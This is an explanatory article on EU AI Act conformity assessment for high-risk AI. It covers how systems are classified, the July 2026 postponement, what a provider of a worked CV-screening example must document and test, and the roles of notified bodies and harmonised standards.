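# Conformity assessment, verification and validation, and post-market monitoring of high-risk AI products

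## What is conformity assessment, and which AI products must go through it?

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets the legal requirements for sale. Manufacturers of lifts, toys, pressure vessels and medical devices must complete it before they can sell in the European Union. The AI Act, an EU regulation in force since August 2024, extends the procedure to AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, which it calls high-risk AI systems. Most of the Act's duties on testing, documentation and monitoring apply to these systems, but most AI software is not classed as high-risk. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (reproduced from the EU's Official Journal in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

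### The EU method for product safety

EU product law follows a common pattern, the New Legislative Framework. The law sets only the essential requirements, for instance that a machine must protect its operator from moving parts. The technical detail (how wide a gap, which test, how many repetitions) comes from standards. Manufacturers don't have to follow these, but if they follow a harmonised standard, the law presumes that their product meets the requirements it covers. The manufacturer then carries out the conformity assessment, signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies, though people often mistake it for government approval, and it allows the product to be sold throughout the EU. National market surveillance authorities police the market afterwards and can order a product's withdrawal or recall.

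Some products need a more demanding assessment than others. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe eight main procedures, called modules A to H. Under module A, which is meant for simple, low-risk products, the manufacturer checks its own design and production. In most of the other modules, a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated for the work, examines the design, the production or both. Whether product law requires an outside check of a product also helps determine whether the AI inside it is high-risk.

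### Who is responsible, and for what use

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A software firm that sells a CV-ranking program under its own brand is a provider, even if a contractor wrote all the code. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A supermarket chain that uses the program to choose cashiers is a deployer.

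The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies for the system, including its setting and conditions. A kitchen scale sold for weighing flour is not intended for dosing medicine, however accurate it may be. Under Article 3(12) of the Act, the intended purpose is determined from the advertising as well as the instructions for use and the technical documentation, so a sales brochure can change a system's legal class. If a provider presents its system as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission counts those uses as intended. Forbidding them in the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertising promotes them.

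Two more terms come from engineering. Verification is a check that a system meets its specification: a laboratory measures whether a smoke alarm sounds at the smoke density, and with the loudness, that its designers wrote down. Validation is a check that the system does what its users need in the place where they will use it, for example whether the alarm wakes a family asleep behind closed doors. An alarm can pass verification and fail validation, if the designers specified too quiet a siren. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "validation data", meaning data that they hold back to tune a model during development. Article 10 of the Act uses the word in that sense.)

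### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first depends on existing EU product laws, listed in Annex I, which cover toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices, machinery, vehicles, aircraft and other products. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets both of these conditions: it is itself a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product.

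A component can be a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. The European Commission gives the example of household gas appliances. An AI system that optimises combustion to save energy has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. An AI system that schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome of a failure is a cold room or a higher bill.

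Some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment by a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. The Commission still treats the assessment as "required" when deciding whether a product is high-risk, and it relies on a recital in the EU's new toy regulation with the same interpretation. Article 43(3) of the AI Act, in the version that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, supports this reading, although a manufacturer could object that the Commission is stretching the word "required". The article lets makers of high-risk products keep the option of self-assessment only if they also apply standards that cover the AI Act's own requirements. That rule would apply to no products if having the option took a product out of the high-risk class.

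The second route, Article 6(2), has nothing to do with whether a physical product exists. Annex III names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area, only the listed uses are high-risk, though the European Commission can amend the list. The Commission stresses that having a human make the final decision does not change a system's classification, because it does not change what the system is for.

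Article 6(3) then provides an exemption, open only to systems on the Annex III route. A provider may treat its system as not high-risk if the system does at least one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
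- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

All four cover systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. In the Commission's example from border control, software that files visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but software that marks a document as "less useful" cannot, because that label is already an assessment of the case. A provider cannot obtain the exemption by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission assesses the combination as one system. The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, health or reliability.

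The provider makes this assessment itself, under the supervision of the authorities, so the Commission's guidelines matter a good deal in practice. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the 2 February deadline recorded in IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The European Commission's help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still presented them as a draft in September 2026, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also predates the July amendment, which prevails wherever the two differ.

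### What the July 2026 amendment changed

Under the original Act, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027. The amendment, signed on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, delayed the Annex III rules by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I rules by twelve, to 2 August 2028. Its recitals mainly attribute the delay to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. The European standards bodies did miss deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month. Industry pressure also contributed. IAPP reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year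 pause.

The amendment also narrowed what counts as a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Article 6(1c) excludes products that need an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

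This change is probably smaller than it sounds. In its draft from May, the Commission already interpreted the old definition in much the same way, and the gas appliance above remains a safety component under Article 6(1b). But Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety, not property, so an efficiency system whose failure could ruin a warehouse of goods without hurting anyone no longer appears to count as a safety component.

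The amendment changed the rules for machinery more, moving it from Section A of Annex I to Section B to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. For products in Section A, the AI Act's requirements apply and form part of the ordinary product assessment. For products in Section B, which already included vehicles and aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly, so the requirements have to be added through the sector's own law. In exchange for the move, the Commission must write requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For the products that stay in Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which duties it will limit because product law already gives equal protection.

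Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system first sold before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Recital 39 extends this exemption to later units of the same model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the start date may keep selling identical ones without a new assessment. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without being subject to the Act, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives providers an incentive to launch early. The main exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

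The amendment's other changes are less relevant to conformity assessment. They simplify documentation for smaller companies, give the Commission's AI Office sole enforcement power over certain systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model, and, from 2 December 2026, ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

### Duties outside the postponed chapter

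The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the main duties of providers and deployers. Article 72 on post-market monitoring, Article 73 on reporting serious incidents, and Article 86 on a person's right to an explanation of certain decisions are outside those sections. Article 113 sets no separate date for them, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application.

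Articles 72, 73 and 86 very likely have no practical effect yet. All three concern high-risk AI systems, and Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is among the postponed rules. Article 111(2) also exempts the operators of existing systems from "this Regulation", not merely from Chapter III, so a system sold today would escape all three articles, along with everything else, until its design changes significantly after the start date. This is a serious obstacle for someone who seeks an explanation under Article 86 by arguing that Annex III already plainly lists credit-scoring systems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its template for monitoring plans, which also fits this reading. However, the reading is inferred from the wording, and a court could disagree, particularly about Article 86, where an individual's right is at stake.

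### Four cases

A tool that reads CVs, scores the applicants and gives a recruiter a shortlist is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment and selection. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies such a tool as high-risk even where recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking remains a primary input to their decision. The exemption does not apply, since the tool shapes the outcome and will normally profile the applicants as well. Software that schedules interviews is exempt, as is software that only arranges CVs in a searchable database. A program that helps applicants improve their own CVs is not a listed use at all. The high-risk requirements apply to the screening tool from 2 December 2027.

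A sepsis alert monitors hospital patients' readings and warns staff of a possible life-threatening reaction to infection. Because its purpose is clinical, it probably falls under medical-device law and follows the Annex I route. It is high-risk if that law requires a notified body to assess it, as is generally the case for software that informs diagnosis, and the high-risk requirements would then apply from 2 August 2028. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, but the European Commission limits that entry to systems that are not medical devices, such as a tool that orders the queue in an emergency department without any clinical assessment.

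The robot's safety sensor is a camera system that detects a person inside the robot's working area and stops the machine. The Commission gives this as an example of a safety function, so the sensor is high-risk wherever machinery law requires a third-party assessment. Before July 2026, its provider would have had to meet the AI Act's requirements directly. Now the provider will have to meet equivalent requirements under the Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has written them.

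A spam filter for ordinary email is not high-risk because it is neither a safety component of a regulated product nor a use listed in Annex III. That list is exhaustive, so the filter's risks need no further weighing. The technique the filter uses does not affect this result. If a company trained the same kind of classifier to discard weak job applications from a recruiter's inbox and sold it for that purpose, it would be providing a high-risk AI system.

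## What must a provider show before a high-risk AI system is sold?

A provider must show that its system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, and it must run the quality management system that Article 17 prescribes. Each requirement produces a document or test result that an assessor can ask to see, and each depends on the others. The risk analysis determines what the provider tests, the tests yield the error rates, and the error rates go into the instructions for the customer. The Act sets almost no numerical thresholds, and it does not specify how accurate a system must be or how much risk may remain.

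A small software company, invented for this example along with all its figures, wants to sell a CV-screening tool. It states the tool's intended purpose as ranking applications for supermarket cashier jobs, for a recruiter who reads every shortlisted application and can open the others. The Act ties the risk analysis, the data and the level of accuracy to this intended purpose.

### Risks and foreseeable misuse

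The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the company to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them and adopt measures against them. The company must repeat these steps throughout the system's life. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which need not be malicious. For example, a busy recruiter may never open applications ranked below the shortlist, or a supermarket chain may use the tool to rank candidates for store manager, a job the company never tested it for.

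An assessor would ask for the risk file, which should list each hazard, the people it affects, the measure taken, the remaining risk and the name of whoever accepted it. The provider must first reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't eliminate. It must also inform the deployer and, where appropriate, train them. If the software could block rankings of applications for jobs it hasn't been tested on, a warning in the manual would probably not be enough.

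Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act provides no scale for that judgement and does not specify who makes it. In practice the provider decides first, and a notified body or an authority may later disagree. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original version of this test unworkable and argued that it should include reasonableness and cost–benefit analysis. The final text partly reflects this, since it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, but it contains no cost–benefit test.

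Article 9 also requires testing before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider set before the tests. This is one of the Act's more useful rules, because a company that sees its results first can always find a threshold that they meet. Annex IV, the Act's list of required documentation, includes test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, so an assessor can check whether the thresholds were set before the results were known.

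### The data

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. The data must also suit the place and setting in which the system will be used, so job applications from software engineers in California would be poor data for a tool that ranks applicants for cashier jobs in Portugal. The provider must record where the data came from, how it labelled and cleaned them, what it assumes they measure, and which gaps it found.

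For a CV tool, the hardest of these assumptions concerns the labels. If "suitable" means a recruiter once invited the applicant to an interview, the tool learns past recruiters' preferences, including any prejudice against older applicants or career breaks. A test set with labels from the same source won't reveal the problem, because repeating the prejudice raises the tool's score. The company therefore has two experienced recruiters label 2,000 test applications against written job criteria, with names and photographs removed. They find 400 suitable applicants, of whom 80 are aged 50 or over.

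The assessor would want the labelling instructions, a description of each data set, a breakdown of the test set by group, and an explanation of how the company separated test data from training data. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses this separation for skin-cancer detection. Keeping all images of one patient on the same side of the split gives a better idea of performance on new patients, though it makes the test set harder to balance in other respects. The same would hold for keeping together the applications of a person who applied to several supermarkets. The paper also warns that a test set can have the right proportions of women and of older people and still misrepresent older women.

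A CV often reveals age and sex, but checking for bias by ethnicity or disability requires data that EU law specially protects. Article 4a, which replaced a paragraph of Article 10 in the July 2026 amendment, lets providers process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Under the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, providers may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also restrict access to the protected data, share them with nobody else and delete them once the bias has been corrected.

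### How accurate is accurate enough?

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of correct answers, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the Commission's request for standards uses the word more broadly, to mean a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. The provider must therefore decide how to measure that capability. The researchers divide this decision into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result to accept. They argue that each choice is partly a value judgment.

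Their running example is melanoma, a rare and dangerous skin cancer. An app on the market advertises 99.8% accuracy, yet a program that told everyone in the general population they were healthy could score about as well. The supermarket tool has a milder version of this problem, since a program that rejected everybody would be right about 80% of the test applications. Suppose the company has two versions that do better:

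| Result on 2,000 test applications | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted, of 400 | 360 | 240 |
| Suitable applicants missed | 40 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted, of 1,600 | 240 | 60 |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that are correct) | 86% | 89% |
| Recall (share of suitable applicants found) | 90% | 60% |
| Precision (share of the shortlist that is suitable) | 60% | 80% |

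Version B is more accurate, but it misses four times as many suitable people. The F1 score, a popular metric that takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall, reverses the ranking, giving A 0.72 and B 0.69. The company could also weight the errors explicitly. If missing a suitable applicant is U times as bad as shortlisting an unsuitable one, A's errors add up to 40U + 240 and B's to 160U + 60, so A is better if U is above 1.5. U depends on how much an applicant's lost chance matters compared with a recruiter's wasted time, which the company's customers pay for. No experiment can determine U. In the melanoma case, U would weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some ethicists reject any such ratio.

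Averages can also hide differences between groups. Suppose version A finds 304 of the 320 suitable applicants under 50 (95%) but only 56 of the 80 aged 50 or over (70%). The 70% figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way because it is based on only 80 people. Annex IV requires the provider to document accuracy for the specific groups the system is meant to be used on, so both figures belong in the file. The Act sets no maximum gap, but employment equality law may forbid one this large.

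The company still has to set the threshold. Human performance seems a natural benchmark, but the company would have to decide whether the tool should match the average recruiter or the best one. The threshold also depends on the tool's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a melanoma detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should outperform dermatologists, while lower performance might be acceptable in one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. By the same reasoning, the CV tool needs higher recall if recruiters in practice never look below the shortlist.

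Someone once had to make a similar choice about how strong a lift cable must be, and lift makers now simply follow the standard. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that standards can't settle the matter in the same way for AI, because its uses are too varied and there is too little agreement on tolerable error rates. They expect the planned European standard on accuracy to prescribe how providers select, measure and document their metrics, but not what results they must achieve. Their case rests on analysis rather than a survey of how providers actually choose, but the arithmetic above doesn't depend on such a survey. At least for tools like this one, an assessor can check whether the company gave reasons for its metric and threshold, but can't look up which ones are right.

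### Robustness and security

Article 15 also requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and to withstand attempts to manipulate it. The company might rerun its test with the same CVs in different layouts, with spelling mistakes or as poor scans, and report how far the rankings move. It should also test tricks that applicants will use, such as pasting the job advertisement into the CV in white text. An assessor would ask for both reports. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist for the article, likewise includes documented error rates and records of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions.

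If the tool keeps learning from recruiters' choices after release, the company must also deal with feedback loops. Recruiters mostly choose among the people the tool has shortlisted, so their choices would tend to confirm its earlier rankings. Under certain conditions, a system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This rule already existed in another law, and the July amendment spells it out.

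### Instructions, oversight and logs

The deployer, here a supermarket chain, sees only part of this evidence. Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the foreseeable misuses that could cause harm. The provider must include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". This duty is weaker than the corresponding one in Annex IV, so authorities may learn of a performance gap between groups that customers are not told about. For a recruitment tool, though, leaving out the 70% hardly seems appropriate, since the employer chooses among the applicants.

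Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people in charge of it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. For machinery the safe state is often standstill, but the CV tool should do more than freeze the screen, because applicants would then wait while the vacancy closed. The company's stop function removes the scores, holds back any unsent rejection letters and lists all applications by date of arrival. An assessor would ask the company to demonstrate it.

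The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness is a low bar, and the Act does not require proof that recruiters catch mistakes. A careful company could test whether they do by planting wrong rankings in a trial and counting how many the recruiters correct. If they corrected hardly any, the company would struggle to defend human review as a safeguard in its risk file.

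Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both provider and deployer. The Act lists minimum fields for remote biometric identification, but for other systems, as the guide *Record-keeping* notes, it gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The company chooses these:

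- date and time
- version of the model
- code numbers for the vacancy and the application
- score and rank
- whether the recruiter opened the application, and what the recruiter decided
- errors, and any use of the stop function

An assessor could pick one application from a trial run and ask the company to reconstruct from its logs what happened to it. If the logs left out the recruiter's decisions, they would show how the tool ranked people but not whether anyone disagreed with the ranking.

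### The technical documentation and the quality system

The provider must put all this evidence in the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires it to complete before sale and then keep up to date. Annex IV also requires the documentation to cover the design choices and their rationale, what the system optimises for, the trade-offs made to meet the requirements, any use of other companies' pre-trained models, and the plan for monitoring after sale. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics are appropriate. This explanation is the natural place to defend the choice between versions A and B, and an assessor should be suspicious if it only defines accuracy.

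Besides the technical documentation for each system, a provider needs a quality management system that describes how the company works. Article 17 requires written policies, procedures and instructions that cover a strategy for regulatory compliance, design control, changes to the system, risk management and monitoring after sale. Providers can follow EN 18286, a European standard written for this purpose. An assessor would ask for records showing that staff follow the procedures, such as the minutes of the meeting that approved version A or the record of a fault found in an internal audit and then corrected.

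### From legal text to checks

An assessor still has to turn these articles into practical checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) proposes a systematic way to do this. It sorts the Act's duties under eleven requirements. Seven of them, including transparency and human oversight, come from the EU's earlier ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The paper then splits the eleven into 48 sub-requirements and attaches 66 checks, drawn mainly from technical standards, an auditing manual and research papers. Each check is either a control, which examines a process or document, or a test, which examines how the system behaves. A check can target the data, the model, the company's processes, the final product, or several of these.

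Their tables contain 53 controls and 13 tests, so assessors working from this list would spend most of their effort checking whether the provider has the right procedures and records. This balance partly reflects the Act, which demands a great deal of documentation. But some controls go further than Articles 9 to 15, such as a check that the provider has appointed an independent ethics committee or officer, so a provider that treated the list as a statement of the law would do more than the law requires.

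Buscemi and colleagues try out the mapping on software that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. For many of the checks, they record what the developers did, such as simulating heavy network traffic, attacking the system with manipulated messages and sending low-confidence detections to a person for review. Other entries in their table are still instructions, for example to provide a detection rate and to ensure that the system has a fallback mode. The table gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate and has no entries for the requirement on societal and environmental well-being. Under fairness, it records that the developers balanced their attack data, which has little to do with discrimination. The example also fits the AI Act only loosely, because the Act barely applies to vehicles directly.

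The case shows that engineers can use the mapping to organise their evidence and spot what is missing. It is still unknown whether the software is good enough, or whether two assessors with the same list would reach the same verdict. A trial of whether assessors agree would be valuable, since consistency between them is a main purpose of the mapping.

### What compliance costs

The Commission published cost estimates with its original proposal in April 2021. For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, together 5% to 9% of the system's value. Deployers would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where the use called for it. These figures exclude the quality management system, which the study behind the estimates priced at €193,000 to €330,000 to set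 up, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that already has such a system would only need to extend it, and a large provider can spread the cost over many products, but for a company that makes a single CV tool, the cost could exceed the tool's value.

All these figures predate the final text and should be read as rough guesses. They suggest that the burden falls mainly on small firms entering a regulated market for the first time, and the July amendment gives most of its relief to those firms. Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", may present their technical documentation on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The effort required by Article 17 must be proportionate to the provider's size, and independent small firms may meet parts of the article in a simplified way. But the amendment keeps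 the required level of protection the same for providers of every size. Our company would save on paperwork but would still have to pay two recruiters to label 2,000 applications.

People disagree about whether the remaining burden is proportionate. According to the amendment's recitals, it has been "heavier than expected" because of the delays that led to the postponement, not because of the requirements themselves. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues worry instead that providers will comply superficially and give too little thought to the harm their systems could do. Both complaints can be justified if providers spend heavily on documents that nobody uses to question the choice of metric. Simpler forms would reduce the expense, but assessors would still need the expertise to ask why the company preferred one version to another.

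### Declaration, CE mark and registration

After the assessment, the provider issues an EU declaration of conformity, identifying the system, stating that it complies with the Act and taking sole responsibility for that statement. Annex IV requires a copy in the technical documentation. For software like the CV tool, the CE mark can be digital if users can easily reach it through the interface.

Providers of most Annex III systems must also register themselves and the system in an EU database before sale. The entry includes the intended purpose, a copy of the declaration and, outside law enforcement and migration, the instructions for use. Most of the database is public, so a rejected applicant who knows which tool the supermarket used could look up its declared accuracy. Providers that rely on the exemption in Article 6(3) must register too, although the July amendment shortened their entry.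 They must still document why they consider the system not high-risk and show that assessment to the authorities on request.

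## Who checks the system, its provider or an independent body?

For most high-risk uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own system, and no outsider has to see it before sale. The assessor who asks for the CV tool's risk file and signed test reports would therefore be a colleague of the people who wrote them, or a consultant the company pays. Some biometric systems and many regulated products, such as medical devices, must instead be assessed by a notified body. Article 43 of the AI Act sets out which procedure applies to each system.

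### Internal control

*Annex VI* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists three steps for the provider's own check. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI. It then verifies that its development process and post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

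Annex VI does not require the people who do this to be independent of the development team, nor does it require new tests. If a company tested its tool badly but documented the tests accurately, it would catch the problem only if its own reviewer was critical enough at the second step. The prospect of a later inspection is mainly what keeps the provider honest, because it has taken sole responsibility for the declaration and the authorities can demand the file. It is too early to say how effective that prospect will be. The duties start in December 2027, and the effect will depend largely on how many files the authorities open.

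### Assessment by a notified body

In the other route, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VII*, the provider first applies to a notified body of its choice. It must declare that it has not lodged the same application with any other body, so it can't apply to several and accept the most lenient decision. The notified body assesses the quality management system against Article 17 and gives a reasoned decision, then examines the technical documentation of each AI system.

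At this second stage, the notified body can get full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires this, and it can demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. If the CV tool had to take this route, the notified body could object that 80 suitable applicants aged 50 or over are too few to make the 70% recall estimate precise, and ask for several hundred more.

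Access to the trained model, including its parameters, is harder to get. The notified body must first exhaust all other reasonable means of verifying conformity, find them insufficient and make a reasoned request. This restriction may matter little for a CV tool, since an assessor can learn a lot by submitting applications and reading the scores. It would matter more if the assessor suspected behaviour that ordinary test cases don't trigger.

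The notified body then issues a certificate or refuses one, with detailed reasons. If it refuses because the training data were inadequate, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits, during which it may retest the system. It must also assess any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose.

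### Which systems take which route

The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the rules for Annex III. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* rewrote the article's paragraph on regulated products.

| System | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
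| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, on the Annex VII route | A market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law prescribes |

The Commission can extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to the other Annex III uses. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of assessors is therefore a lawful reason to leave the assessment of hiring and credit-scoring tools to their providers.

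In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's national accreditation body, mapped the procedures for each category of regulated product. They found all eight modules, A to H, in use somewhere. The procedure in Annex VII of the AI Act closely resembles a variant called H1, which few of the product laws offer. Several of the modules those laws do offer involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality management, although quality management is central to both of the AI Act's own procedures.

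The amendment, which was still a proposal when Jacobs and colleagues wrote, appears to close most of this gap. The new Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system for products too, and imports Annex VII's rules on periodic audits. Jacobs and colleagues' other main complaint still stands. If a product's own law treats it as simple enough to skip outside assessment, the AI inside it is not high-risk, even if the AI is what makes the product dangerous. They give the example of custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient. Medical-device law puts such software in its highest risk class but exempts it from outside assessment because it is custom-made and not implanted.

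The amendment also settles that a system that falls under both Annex I, Section A and Annex III follows the product route.

### What a harmonised standard is worth

A provider that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts its compliance has to show why. Without a standard, the provider must make the whole argument for compliance itself. The presumption begins only when the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

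So far EN 18286, on quality management, has been adopted and cited. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards organisations that write the AI standards, adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft, defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO 9001 includes customer expectations. A supermarket might be pleased with a CV tool that fills vacancies quickly but unfairly, yet the tool would still be of poor quality under the draft's definition. The draft also has an annex on consulting affected people about their rights.

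Many companies had hoped to use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI. The European Commission explained in its reply to the European Ombudsman that it had rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 because the standard uses a different concept of risk and its management system has a different objective.

It is less clear what presumption EN 18286 creates. The standard covers Article 17, which is in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. But for such systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* limits the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15). The European Commission's formal request for standards describes the presumption similarly, mentioning Articles 9 to 15. Read literally, these texts give a provider that fully follows EN 18286 no legal presumption that it complies with Article 17.

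The EU institutions seem to assume that a standard can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 to see whether it could do so, and the July amendment adds a sentence to Article 40(2) calling for standards that help with the "presumption of conformity" under both Section 2 and Section 3. But the legislators did not change Article 40(1), which creates the presumption. A court could read the new sentence as confirming what the Act always meant, or it could insist that a presumption needs an explicit basis. I expect few authorities to challenge a quality system built on a standard that the Commission requested, reviewed and cited, but a cautious provider should still keep its own evidence for each part of Article 17.

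Whoever does the checking, compliance with EN 18286 is little evidence that a particular system works. A company could run an exemplary quality system and still sell a tool that misses three in ten suitable applicants over 50. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as the first of a set, with later standards to cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging, among other subjects. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists data quality and transparency, and the Commission's request for standards includes human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

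Until those standards arrive, the provider of a biometric system cannot choose internal control unless the Commission writes common specifications. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance. Product manufacturers that want to assess themselves by relying on standards have the same problem. The delay in standards therefore creates extra work for notified bodies, which are also short of capacity.

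*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) links the delay to technical features of AI, namely its random behaviour and its dependence on data. The drafts also had more ordinary problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together, which the Commission found when it reviewed all of them in February 2025.

### Private committees and public rights

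Unlike a standard for a lift cable, which raises few questions about rights, a standard for AI may have to specify how a provider should look for discrimination and which findings require action. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that the standards bodies will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems to protect fundamental rights. These bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are private organisations. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in a letter to a critic that bringing fundamental rights into product-safety law might look like a new challenge for standard-setters.

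The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It relied on a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. If they are law, the group argued, the public should know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and open the committees' minutes. It also said that a few large companies dominated the work. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September and asked to inspect documents as well as receive answers (Anjinho, 2025).

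The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). It accepted that it must monitor the drafting in detail and check the result, but said that the standards organisations are responsible for the technical content. Seven of its officials follow the AI committee as non-voting observers. The Commission said it did not hold the experts' affiliations because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. It also argued that the public has no special right to the minutes and drafts, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited.

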